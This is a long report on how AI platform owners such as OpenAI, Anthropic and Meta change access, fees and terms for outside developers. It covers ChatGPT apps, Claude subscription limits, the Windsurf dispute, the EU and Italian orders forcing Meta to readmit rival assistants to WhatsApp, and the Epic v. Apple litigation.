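Salminen and Teixeira also recommended a strong brand, arguing that a platform owner can copy a feature more easily than a name. A brand may protect developers less on AI assistants. Someone who wants to look at houses on a phone taps the icon for Redfin, a property site. In ChatGPT the model chooses the app, and Haldar, who built a small test app, pointed out in *The Birth of a New Platform* that the user may not care whether it picks Redfin or its competitor Zillow. A brand still helps if people ask for it by name.

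OpenAI's plugin guidelines largely prevent developers from promoting one another's apps, which was another of the 2014 ideas. Apps may not carry advertisements or tell the model to use another app to finish a task.

Collective action has more support in theory. Salminen and Teixeira argued that a platform owner depends on developers as a group even when it can ignore each of them, so organised protest is a credible threat. The bargaining models also predict that published terms should improve if enough developers would leave. But every developer benefits from better terms whether or not it joined the protest, so each has a reason to let others take the risk. The developers whose departure would hurt the platform most, such as Spotify, can also negotiate individually.

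For a small developer, a direct relationship with customers is probably better value than offering the app on a second assistant. In the example, half of the subscribers who come through ChatGPT would move to Acme's website if the app disappeared. If Acme could raise that share to three-quarters by having their email addresses and a website they already know, it would lose $1,750 a month instead of $3,500. The second version gave the same protection but needed monthly upkeep.

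OpenAI lets Acme bill its existing subscribers itself and keep their details, but Acme cannot sign up new subscribers inside ChatGPT and may collect only the data it needs there. OpenAI also allows temporary discounts elsewhere, so Acme could offer one to people who subscribe on its website, but could not advertise the discount in its ChatGPT listing.

Some people will also give up at the sign-in page if an app requires an account, as most of P21's Alexa users did. A notes service needs accounts anyway, but a game or a unit converter does not. Direct channels are also better at keeping customers than at finding new ones. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much developers of assistant apps earn directly, so the value of direct channels as a defence is a matter of judgement.

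A contract that fixed the commission or guaranteed notice before removal would give stronger protection, but few developers can get one. Platform owners have some reason to want exclusive deals with outside developers, yet Bresnahan and colleagues found that even these were rare on iPhones and Android phones. A few popular games were exclusive to one system for a short time after launch. Acme may have more success with customer contracts. A company that buys a year's subscription for its staff owes Acme the money whichever assistant the staff use.

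### When platforms change together

A second platform protects a developer only if it does not shut out the app at the same time as the first. Suppose each of two platforms has a 10% chance of shutting out an app in a given year. The developer loses both platforms in 1% of years if the shutouts are independent, but in 5% of years if half of the shutouts on one platform coincide with a shutout on the other.

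Platforms have made similar changes at similar times. Voice developers who had built for both Alexa and Google Assistant lost income on one platform and access to the other within a few years. An independent Google Calendar tool that worked with both Claude and ChatGPT would have faced a first-party rival on both within four months. Companies competing for the same users watch the same market and copy each other's products, so a popular feature is at risk on every assistant at once.

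A shared standard creates another common risk, because a mistake in a new version would affect every platform where the app runs. Earlier versions of MCP relied on a continuing session between assistant and server, but the core of the version released on July 28, 2026 is stateless, so the server does not have to remember earlier exchanges. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) called it one of the most significant releases so far and said that Claude's products were adopting it. Developers can make such a change once for all assistants, which takes less work than adapting to each owner's own format, but they have little say over its timing.

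We can't tell from the phone studies how many users would follow an app from one assistant to another. Assistant users may be more willing to move than phone users, because anyone can install a second assistant in a minute, while few people would buy a different phone to keep one app. But they may also have paid for one assistant, connected their accounts to it and got used to its answers, which could keep them there. Before spending $10,000, Acme could ask its subscribers which assistants they already use and which one they would open if Acme Notes left ChatGPT.

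## Records of changed terms and withdrawn access

Since 2023, AI companies have changed developers' terms often enough to leave a record in their policies, help pages and announcements. These documents are reliable evidence of what a rule was and when it took effect. They are weaker evidence of why a company changed it, because a company that wants to hurt a competitor is unlikely to say so. They also rarely mention the developers who objected.

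### OpenAI's changing formats

The first ChatGPT plugins connected ChatGPT to a developer's web service, using a machine-readable description of the requests the service could handle. When OpenAI moved to custom GPTs, developers could reuse that description because GPTs could call outside services in much the same way, but they still had to write the GPT's instructions and win back their users. OpenAI stopped new conversations with plugins on March 19, 2024 and closed the remaining ones three weeks later. It had always called plugins a beta, so developers had some warning that the format might not last.

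Moving from a GPT to an app takes more work because the developer has to run an MCP server, rewrite the GPT's outside connections as MCP tools and design any panels the app shows in the chat. A firm with programmers can manage this, but most makers of GPTs had only written instructions and perhaps uploaded some files, and many probably chose the format because it needed no programming. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a tool that helps people build plugins (杨, *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*, 2026). It may spare these makers some of the work, but they will still have to find their users again.

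The plugin extensions that OpenAI introduced that month are easier on developers because they add to an existing app instead of replacing it. A developer can add a sidebar entry, panels, and a viewer for its own type of file. An app without these features still works, though it may look worse beside competitors that have them.

OpenAI has been much slower to settle how developers get paid. When it opened ChatGPT to all app developers in December 2025, it was exploring options beyond the sale of physical goods, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI said it planned to expand the ways developers could "monetize their work", but gave no date. Nine months later, a software developer who had relied on that plan to build an app in December had paid the costs but not received the expected income.

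OpenAI's *Plugin terms* allow it to test an app at any time, and to refuse or remove one. If a developer withdraws an app, OpenAI may continue to use the app's earlier responses under OpenAI's agreements with users.

### Suggestions and rival documents on the same day

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI made outside apps easier to find and released products that compete with some of them. After months of testing, it announced that ChatGPT would suggest apps during conversations. Users can connect a suggested app on the spot, Сизов reported in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's account. According to 杨, OpenAI was also changing how it ranked apps in the directory and in conversations. Some developers may therefore have gained or lost visibility without changing their apps.

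The launch also brought Dots, agents that work for a user in the background. A Dot can draw on more than 4,000 apps in ChatGPT, including any the user has already connected, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the event. Wang and colleagues had found 888 apps in the directory in May, though the two counts may not cover the same things. When nobody is using a Dot, it looks for ways to help and can read from connected apps, but it is not allowed to send messages or change anything.

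This could bring a notes service far more use than people would give it by hand, and would help a service that sells subscriptions more than one that depends on people looking at its panels. Each Dot also has its own web browser and can sign in to sites with the user's saved passwords, so it may be able to use a service that has no ChatGPT app. That would weaken the position of a company such as Booking that keeps its best features on its own website. Websites can try to block such agents. Shipper, who tested a Dot for several days, found it too buggy to recommend.

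OpenAI's own document tools were less welcome news for makers of office software. Sam Altman said OpenAI released them because almost no existing productivity software was designed for people and AI to work in together, which fits the lag Shipper noticed in Google Docs. Shipper also called Space an easy replacement for Proof, a document editor Shipper had been using. OpenAI also released a plugin that writes up meetings, competing with startups that sell the same service. Users would be less tied to the new suite because OpenAI planned to let them export its slides to PowerPoint or Google Slides.

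No public data show whether the document and meeting apps lost users afterwards. Space is meant to replace Notion's product, but Notion was already a partner in OpenAI's login program and also became a partner in its new allowance scheme. Notion may have judged that customers who use both products were worth more to it than a protest.

### Spending a ChatGPT allowance in other products

When OpenAI made "Sign in with ChatGPT" official on August 2, 2026, it was only a way to log in. Six companies took part at first, according to Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026). Under the August version of OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, partners received the user's name, email address and any profile picture.

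In September OpenAI began letting Plus and Pro subscribers spend their AI allowance in partner products. The current version of the page describes this as a separate permission, so users can log in without granting it. OpenAI leaves the permission off by default. Users can limit how much each product uses and decide whether it may also spend credits they have bought. OpenAI chose the partners, and other developers can fill in a form to express interest.

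Partners save on computing when their customers bring their own OpenAI allowance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a writing tool charges $20 a month and spends $12 of that on an AI model, leaving $8. If its customers use their own allowance, the developer can cut the price to $10 and still earn $2 more from each of them. But if OpenAI reduces the allowance so that it runs out halfway through the month, the developer must either pay $6 for the rest, and earn $4, or let the tool stop working until the allowance renews. This is a form of hold-up, because the developer would find it hard to raise the price again after advertising the lower one.

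On the day of the launch, OpenAI announced that it would halve the usage included in the $200 Pro plan from October 30, as Constantin reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (2026). In late November it announced that ChatGPT's more advanced reasoning, its Work agent and Codex would share one allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans from December. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users starting in December*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how large the new limits would be. A subscriber who uses Codex heavily may have little left for a partner's coding tool.

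Cost is a plausible reason for the cuts. 虎嗅网's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), a Chinese article on subscribers' complaints, cites an estimate that running the models for a subscriber who fully uses the $200 plan could cost OpenAI more than $4,000 a month. OpenAI did not aim the cuts at partners, and Codex users lost as much as anyone.

The partners also gained the customer's email address, which P21, the Alexa developer, could rarely get. According to Firerun, Supabase, a database service among the six original partners, adds the ChatGPT login to a customer's existing account alongside GitHub and email. If OpenAI ended the arrangement, Supabase could still contact its customers and they could still log in. Losing the allowance would be harder to repair, because customers used to free AI would have to pay for it or accept a product with less of it. OpenAI records which products people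 sign in to and what permissions they grant, which could help it decide what to build next.

### Selling through the Marketplace

Under the Marketplace that OpenAI announced in September, an eligible customer can now pay a partner out of money it has already committed to spend with OpenAI. Before the announcement, a partner that wanted a large customer's business had to persuade that customer to find new money.

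If a company has committed to spend $5 million with OpenAI this year but will probably use only $4.4 million, it loses the remaining $600,000 unless it finds something else to buy. A partner's $100,000 product in the Marketplace therefore costs it almost nothing extra, and a competitor outside the Marketplace may have to offer a large discount to win the sale. OpenAI benefits too, since customers will commit more if they can spend the surplus on partners' products.

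The partners give up less here than in the allowance scheme. Adobe and Salesforce already have contracts with many of these companies and can sell to them directly. A small firm that made most of its sales through the Marketplace would be more exposed, because a customer that cut its commitment to OpenAI might also drop the firm's software. However, small firms first need OpenAI's approval to sell there.

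### Approval for services that pass on OpenAI's models

Some companies resell access to AI models instead of building products with them. Model routers or gateways, such as OpenRouter, let developers reach models from many suppliers through one account and one connection. This makes switching suppliers easier, which gives developers better outside options when they bargain with any one supplier.

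OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) requires "prior review and approval" for any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". OpenAI announced the requirement on October 21, 2026, to apply from November 20. An application does not need approval merely because it uses OpenAI's models to power its own features. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes that the rest of the policy still applies to such an application.

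According to the policy's changelog, OpenAI used to review developers' applications before launch, and in February 2021 it clarified that they could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. The October 2026 rule brought back prior approval for one kind of business after four years without it.

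OpenAI gave safety as its reason. It described two layers of protection, one inside the model and one provided by the systems and people around it, for example through abuse monitoring. A reseller can remove the second layer. According to 东方财富网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), approved partners must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) explains that a user banned by one reseller should then be unable to move to another.

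虎嗅网 adds a commercial reason. Some resellers in China buy or pool cheap accounts and sell access at 5% to 30% of OpenAI's price. Many do not deliver what they advertise. In one audit, 45.83% of tests failed to confirm that the model was the one the seller had named. The article's main example is b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which had more than two million users and let them log in and pay anonymously. The service would have to change substantially to investigate violations, or stop offering OpenAI's models. The article also suggests that approval could protect established companies such as OpenRouter from new competitors.

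The effect on an app that switches between suppliers depends on how it reaches the models. A customer-service app that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to OpenAI's best can do so freely through its own accounts with the two suppliers. If it uses a router, the router needs OpenAI's approval. If OpenAI refused, the developer would have to open an account with OpenAI and write the switching code, which would probably take a few days for a small app. An app that lets customers choose a model and type whatever they like is harder to classify because the policy does not define direct access.

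The same update also bars developers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to help train a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's models or services. The rule covers scores, rankings and corrections as well as training data. A firm that wants to replace an expensive OpenAI model with a small one trained on that model's answers needs an exception in its contract. OpenAI's reason is that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. This may well be true, but the rule also makes it harder for customers to leave.

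In early December the approval rule had been in force for only two weeks, so there is little evidence yet on how OpenAI uses it. Developers lose little if OpenAI approves services that meet the safety conditions and also sell its competitors' models. The effect would be more serious if OpenAI refused such services or asked for better treatment of its own models in return for approval.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

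Windsurf's 2025 dispute with Anthropic was about model supply, but it shows how quickly a supplier with a rival product can act. Many customers used Windsurf's programming tool with Claude, and Anthropic also sold its own, Claude Code. In May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Later that month Anthropic released its Claude 4 models without giving Windsurf direct access, although competing tools had it from the start.

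On June 3 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of the company's direct capacity for the older Claude 3 models as well, with less than five days' notice. Mohan said Windsurf had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf looked for capacity from other firms that host Claude, stopped offering the models to free users and cut the price of using Google's Gemini. Customers could still connect their own Anthropic accounts.

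Two days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that the company was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. Both explanations are plausible, since Anthropic did lack capacity and few companies would prioritise a customer that their main competitor was about to own. But a shortage alone does not explain why Windsurf lost nearly all of its supply while other programming tools kept theirs.

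Later events support the explanation about ownership. Mohan's public complaint in June had not restored Windsurf's full access to Claude. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, Google hired Mohan and some of the staff, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then regained full access, even though Cognition also competes with Claude Code.

Windsurf offered other models and kept operating, so it was less exposed than a developer whose app exists only inside one assistant. Still, some of its customers had chosen it partly for Claude, and they could get Claude elsewhere within minutes.

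### Claude subscriptions in outside tools

Anthropic's limits on subscriptions in 2026 affected many more developers. A Claude subscription has a fixed monthly fee and a generous usage allowance, while developers who use Anthropic's API pay according to the amount of text processed. For a while, some third-party programming tools let people log in with their subscriptions and use the cheaper allowance, although Anthropic's terms did not permit this.

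In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking tools that presented themselves to its servers as Claude Code, including OpenCode, an open-source competitor. On April 4, with one day's notice, it stopped subscribers from using their allowance in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar products. They could still use these tools with Claude if they paid extra. Manifest, a software vendor, says this narrowed Anthropic's subscriptions to its own apps.

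Anthropic cited limited capacity as the reason. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the company had not designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use Claude. An agent that runs all day consumes far more than a person typing questions, and a flat price works only if most people use much less than their limit. According to estimates in 虎嗅网's article on subscriptions, a $20 Claude plan could provide usage worth about $1,178 at the prices developers pay, and subscriptions brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue while using about 40% of its paid computing for answering requests.

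Heavy users of Claude Code are also expensive to serve, but they kept their allowance. Anthropic said its own tools reuse earlier computations more efficiently, so the same work costs it less. That may justify different limits for outside tools. The rule also gave Claude Code a large price advantage. Competing tools had to charge at or near developer prices, while customers who used their whole allowance could use the same model almost 60 times more cheaply inside Anthropic's product. The cost difference and the price advantage can both be real, but outsiders cannot measure their relative importance without Anthropic's cost data.

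Anthropic softened the change with discounts on extra usage and a credit worth one month's subscription. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, said talking to Anthropic had only delayed the change by a week. He also accused the company of copying popular features before shutting out the open-source tools.

OpenAI, by contrast, let OpenClaw's users log in with a ChatGPT subscription and use their allowance there, which gave the project an alternative. Other developers who wanted to offer the same could not find official instructions. In September, OpenAI introduced a formal scheme with a list of partners it had chosen.

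### Notice and negotiation

These cases became public because somebody lost something or complained, so they overstate how often platforms and developers are in conflict. Thousands of apps work in ChatGPT without making the news, and contract renewals on unchanged terms go unreported. Small developers' troubles also go unreported, including why so many GPTs disappeared. The table therefore shows what a platform can do, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a platform is to do it.

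| Change | Platform decision | Notice | Known room to negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins closed, 2024 | Admission | Three weeks between the end of new conversations and the end of old ones | None |
| Windsurf's Claude capacity cut, 2025 | Admission, by a supplier with a rival product | Under five days | Windsurf offered to pay and failed |
| Claude subscriptions limited in OpenClaw, 2026 | Payment | One day for users | A week's delay, by Steinberger's account |
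| Apps ranked and suggested differently, 2026 | Visibility | Announced at launch | None |
| OpenAI's document tools released, 2026 | Rival product | Announced at launch | None |
| Pro allowance halved, 2026 | Payment | 31 days | None |
| Approval required for gateways, 2026 | Admission | 30 days | Each service applies to OpenAI |

Written rules that applied to everybody came with about a month's notice. For example, on October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced an update to the regions where it does not allow people to use Claude, and applied it from November 12, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Suppliers gave the shortest notice to companies or products they had singled out. With so few cases this may be a coincidence, but a plausible reason is that a company that suspects abuse, or suspects it is dealing with a competitor, does not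 want to give the other side time to prepare.

A developer can rewrite an app's connection to a model in a month, and may be able to get the app through another assistant's review in that time. Few developers could persuade most of their users to follow them that quickly.

The table omits the decision on data, the one that recently moved in developers' favour, when "Sign in with ChatGPT" gave partners their customers' email addresses. OpenAI chose the first six companies to receive this access, just as it chose the partners for the allowance scheme and approved the sellers in the Marketplace. Most developers had no comparable opportunity to negotiate. Individual developers also had little to do with the reversals in these records. Windsurf regained access to Claude after it changed owners, and OpenAI brought back its older models in 2025 after an outcry that included many ordinary users.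 The companies affected by Meta's ban on rival assistants on WhatsApp could turn to competition authorities, which were willing to take up their case.

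## The WhatsApp dispute over rival AI assistants

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. When a traveller messages an airline, the airline's software receives the message, and the answer appears in the same chat. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, designed the interface for customer service, but AI companies adopted it for chatbots, as Kirkwood explains in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* (2026). A developer could attach an assistant to a phone number and reach any WhatsApp user without asking them to install anything.

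The developer also paid Meta nothing to answer users. Meta charges businesses for template messages, such as delivery notices, which they write in advance. Other replies were free if the customer had written recently, according to a copy of Meta's rules in ChatArchitect's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). Unlike a shop, which also sends template messages, an assistant does little except reply.

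OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity all offered assistants through WhatsApp. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp by October 2025, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*. Smaller assistants included Luzia and Poke, a product of The Interaction Company of California that people use by texting it.

### The ban

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the interface's terms to exclude companies that offer general-purpose AI assistants. Other businesses, such as travel agents, could still use it. According to *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, the new terms applied to new accounts immediately and to existing accounts from January 2026. From January 15, Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, was the only one left on WhatsApp, except where an authority had intervened.

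Three months' notice was long compared with the day or the month that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in the cases described earlier. The large companies used the time to leave WhatsApp. OpenAI directed its users there to the ChatGPT app in October, and Microsoft announced its departure in November. A small assistant could also ask its users to move, but many of those users would have had no earlier reason to visit its app or website.

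Small companies complained to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law. *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp* (Foo, 2026) lists the complainants as The Interaction Company, the French startup Agentik and a Spanish competitor.

### Italy acts first

Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into several parts of WhatsApp. On November 25, 2025, the authority widened the case to cover the new terms, and in December it imposed interim measures, temporary orders that bind a company during an investigation. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* covers both steps.

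The authority drew on a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had kept out an app for finding and booking electric-car charging points. Normally, a company that complains of being refused access has to show that it cannot do business without it. The court held that this requirement does not apply when a dominant company has built a platform for others to use as well as itself. In that case, it can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers.

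The ruling helps AI assistants, because nearly all of them have a website or an app and would struggle to show that they cannot exist without WhatsApp. Meta had also clearly built the business interface for other companies to use.

Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp in Italy but charged for their replies. Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation* (2026) reports a fee of about $0.0691 (€0.0572) per non-template reply from February 16, 2026. OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft had closed their WhatsApp chatbots by then.

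### What the fee would cost a small developer

On March 4, 2026, Meta extended paid access to the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Dataconomy reported that the offer was for 12 months and that the fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 for each message the assistant sent, depending on the user's country. ChatArchitect's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* reproduces an example from Meta's rules in which a user in Italy sends one prompt, the assistant answers in three messages, and the developer pays three charges.

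The table multiplies these rates by three hypothetical levels of use. The regular user asks five questions a day and gets one message in reply to each.

| Replies per user per month | Lowest European rate | Italy | Highest European rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (light) | €1.47 | €1.72 | €3.97 |
| 150 (regular) | €7.35 | €8.58 | €19.85 |
| 600 (heavy) | €29.40 | €34.32 | €79.38 |

Suppose a developer has 1,000 regular users in Italy, and 50 of them pay €20 a month for a better version. Each month the developer earns €1,000 and owes Meta €8,580, before paying for the language model. If it dropped its free version, it would keep €11.42 from each subscriber, or 15 cents in the country with the highest rate. A developer whose assistant splits each answer into three messages would owe €25.74 for every €20 subscriber in Italy. Sending each answer as one longer message would cut that by two-thirds.

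A company could therefore have covered the fee if all its users paid and used the service lightly. Offering a free service, as Meta does with Meta AI, would have been close to impossible. Paying customers of AI assistants usually start as free users, so a new company would have found it hard to build a business on these terms.

Ordinary businesses still paid nothing for the same kind of reply in March. Meta charges businesses about 4 to 5 US cents per message, including the AI processing, for its own Business Agent, which answers customers on a company's behalf. An outside assistant in Italy owed nearly 7 cents for delivery alone. The two products have different customers, but the gap makes it hard to explain the fee for rival assistants by the cost of carrying messages.

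### The Commission's order

The Commission opened its investigation on December 4, 2025. In February 2026 it sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal account of what it believes a company has done wrong, and warned that it might order interim measures. Meta replied on March 2 and replaced the ban with the fee two days later, so the Commission had to assess a different policy. On April 15 the Commission sent a second statement, the first to cover Italy, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). After a hearing on May 5, Meta offered a month of free access, as Hancock reported in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* (2026).

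The European Commission issued the order on June 9. It may impose interim measures if a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission explained why it thought the case met both conditions. WhatsApp appeared to have been dominant among consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Meta appeared to have abused that position by closing infrastructure that it had developed for outsiders and previously opened to them. The fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban.

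The order was urgent because small companies and newcomers can still challenge large ones in the market for assistants. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that without the order the market could have "tipped" before the investigation ended. She called WhatsApp a key route to users in Europe and said the fee was "not economically sustainable" for competitors. The figures above support her point about the fee for free services.

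Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, under which assistants paid nothing for access. It must keep them until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reported that Interaction told the press it was "very happy".

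The order covers admission and payment but does not require Meta to make outside assistants as visible as Meta AI. An outside assistant is one contact among many, and users have to know its number or follow a link to it. The Italian authority's original complaint, about how Meta had built Meta AI into the app, comes closer to addressing this difference in visibility.

### Meta's defence

Meta's main public argument is that the EU's order is unfair to paying customers. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it said the Commission had decided that OpenAI and other giants "can use the paid-for WhatsApp Business product for free". It called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay".

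This argument was only partly right in June. Companies paid for templates, but their ordinary replies were free, as the assistants' replies had been. The argument became stronger on October 1, 2026, when Meta began charging all businesses for ordinary replies after the first 1,000 a month from each phone number, according to ChatArchitect's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*. If assistants in Europe keep their old terms, ChatGPT could send millions of free replies while a busy shop pays for its own.

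Giving assistants the shop's terms would not help small developers much, because an allowance of 1,000 replies covers fewer than seven regular users. A much larger allowance would let companies like Agentik avoid charges while OpenAI still paid. That would address Meta's complaint about giants more directly than the flat fee did.

Meta also argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published on October 20, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

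The most serious argument is about whether rival assistants need WhatsApp. People can open ChatGPT, Poke or Luzia without it, and OpenAI's decision to leave within days of Meta's announcement suggests that it could manage. The Commission was concerned about competition in the whole market, including companies that people have not heard of yet. People have to look for a new app or website, but they can message a new WhatsApp contact in a program they already open every day. This makes WhatsApp very useful to newcomers, but it does not show that none could succeed without it.

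The technical argument is harder to accept. Meta readmitted the same assistants once they paid, so its systems could apparently handle them. Days before the order, Meta had also launched its Business Agent, which should bring more automated conversations to WhatsApp. Still, an assistant probably generates more messages per user than an airline, and Meta's costs rise with traffic.

### The appeal and the open questions

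Meta filed an appeal at the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the appeal as a test of a power the Commission rarely uses. The Commission last used it in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. The court seems not to have ruled by early December 2026.

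An appeal does not automatically suspend an order, but the court can suspend one on request. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* cites the case of IMS Health, a supplier of data on medicine sales. The Commission imposed interim measures on the company in 2001, and the court suspended them within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew them. Assistants that returned to WhatsApp in June could lose access again if the court suspended the current order.

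The order also leaves the main case undecided. The Commission has found only that Meta appears to have broken the law, and it must now prove this to the full standard. Steptoe, a law firm, expects the outcome to depend on whether access is indispensable to competing assistants or merely attractive, and on whether losing it eliminates effective competition. The Android Auto ruling may ease the first requirement. The Commission seems to have had that ruling in mind when it described the interface as developed for third parties and once open to them. Meta can reply that it developed the interface for businesses to serve their customers, and that a general-purpose assistant is a different use.

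It is also unclear whether Meta may charge a lower fee. The Commission found that this fee worked like a ban, but that does not make every fee unlawful, and the Android Auto ruling accepted that a platform's owner might ask for appropriate payment. At half a cent per reply, the developer with 1,000 regular users would owe €750 a month, which its €1,000 from subscribers would cover with a little left to pay for the model. A final decision could allow a fee like that. Until then, nobody knows what price a developer should plan for after 2029, or after an earlier ruling.

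The order could last 36 months, but a court could suspend it or a final decision could end it much sooner. If rebuilding an assistant for WhatsApp costs €20,000 and brings in €1,000 a month, the developer needs 20 months to recover the money. A cautious developer would therefore spend less on WhatsApp than it would under a permanent rule, and would collect users' email addresses while the order lasts.

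### Different terms in different countries

Meta's access rules depend on the country code of the user's phone number. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), Meta charges AI assistants for replies to users in markets where the law requires it to admit the assistants. In October it added Türkiye to these markets, without charging for replies there.

| User's phone number | Access for rival assistants | Price per reply |
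|---|---|---|
| Italy | Restored after the national order of December 2025 | €0.0572 from February 2026; free under the EU order of June |
| Rest of the European Economic Area | Restored in March 2026 | €0.0490 to €0.1323; free under the EU order of June |
| Brazil | On Meta's list from March 11, 2026 | $0.0625 |
| Türkiye | On Meta's list from October 15, 2026 | Free |
| Countries with no such requirement | None | – |

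Brazil's authority also investigated the ban, and Meta opened access there a day after it announced its European offer. AI Productivity's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil* (2026) gives the Brazilian price, which Meta was still charging in October, four months after the EU order. A developer therefore pays Meta about $9.40 a month for a regular user in Brazil and nothing for the same user in Portugal.

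The Italian authority acted about a month after it widened its case, while the Commission acted six months after opening its own. Rogers and Fila's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* treats this as a pattern, with the Commission trailing several national and foreign authorities. In this case the Commission's slower order gave developers more than Italy's did. Italy stopped the ban before it reached existing accounts, and Meta was charging for access a month after the ban took effect elsewhere. By June the Commission could address both the ban and the fee, and it ordered Meta to restore the previous access and price.

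The national limits matter most to The Interaction Company, which is American. Half of the complainants are American, according to Ribera. The order lets the company offer Poke to WhatsApp users in Paris, but Poke remains barred from WhatsApp for users with American numbers.

### Dependence and delay

The ban hurt some developers much more than others. OpenAI could lose WhatsApp and still keep most of ChatGPT's audience, which was many times larger than the 50 million people who had ever used it on WhatsApp. Some of those 50 million presumably moved to the ChatGPT app. In terms of the bargaining models, OpenAI's outside option was nearly as good as its position on WhatsApp. The small complainants have not published how much of their income came from WhatsApp, so outsiders cannot calculate their dependence. They spent months on a legal complaint, which suggests that they depended on WhatsApp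 considerably.

The order came almost eight months after Meta announced the ban and nearly five months after the ban took effect for existing accounts. This was fast for a competition case, and the order was simple to write because it only required Meta to return to its earlier terms. Still, a startup that relied on WhatsApp for most of its users could have run out of money in those five months. The order also does not compensate anyone for the interruption or bring back users who switched to another assistant.

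Few individual developers could expect even this much help. The Commission must find a risk to competition, and harm to one company is not enough unless it affects the market. It acted here because Meta appeared dominant and had shut out an entire group of competitors in a market that was still forming. If OpenAI removed one notes app from ChatGPT, a regulator would first have to establish that OpenAI was dominant, and other notes apps would still be in the directory.

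## Phone app-store disputes and how far they apply to AI assistants

Apple and Google have spent more than six years defending their terms for phone app developers against lawsuits and regulators. These disputes cover most of the decisions that owners of assistant platforms now make, so they are a good guide to which complaints courts accept and what developers gain by winning.

### Where the cases stand

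Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, sued Apple and Google in August 2020. Apple won most of its case in 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's antitrust claims but found that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by stopping developers from steering users to other ways to pay. She ordered Apple to allow buttons and links for outside payment. Apple did so in January 2024, but it charged a 27% commission and tightly limited how the links could look. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt of court and banned any commission on these sales. In December the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the contempt finding but ruled that a permanent ban on commissions went too far (*Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, 2025).

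Apple then appealed again. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) lists oral argument for January 11, 2027. The justices will consider only whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not cover the conduct in question. Deciding what commission is fair is still Gonzalez Rogers's job, and Justice Elena Kagan refused in August to pause that work. Apple has until December 8 to hand over a sample of 3,200 documents it had withheld, according to *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games* (Levytam, 2026).

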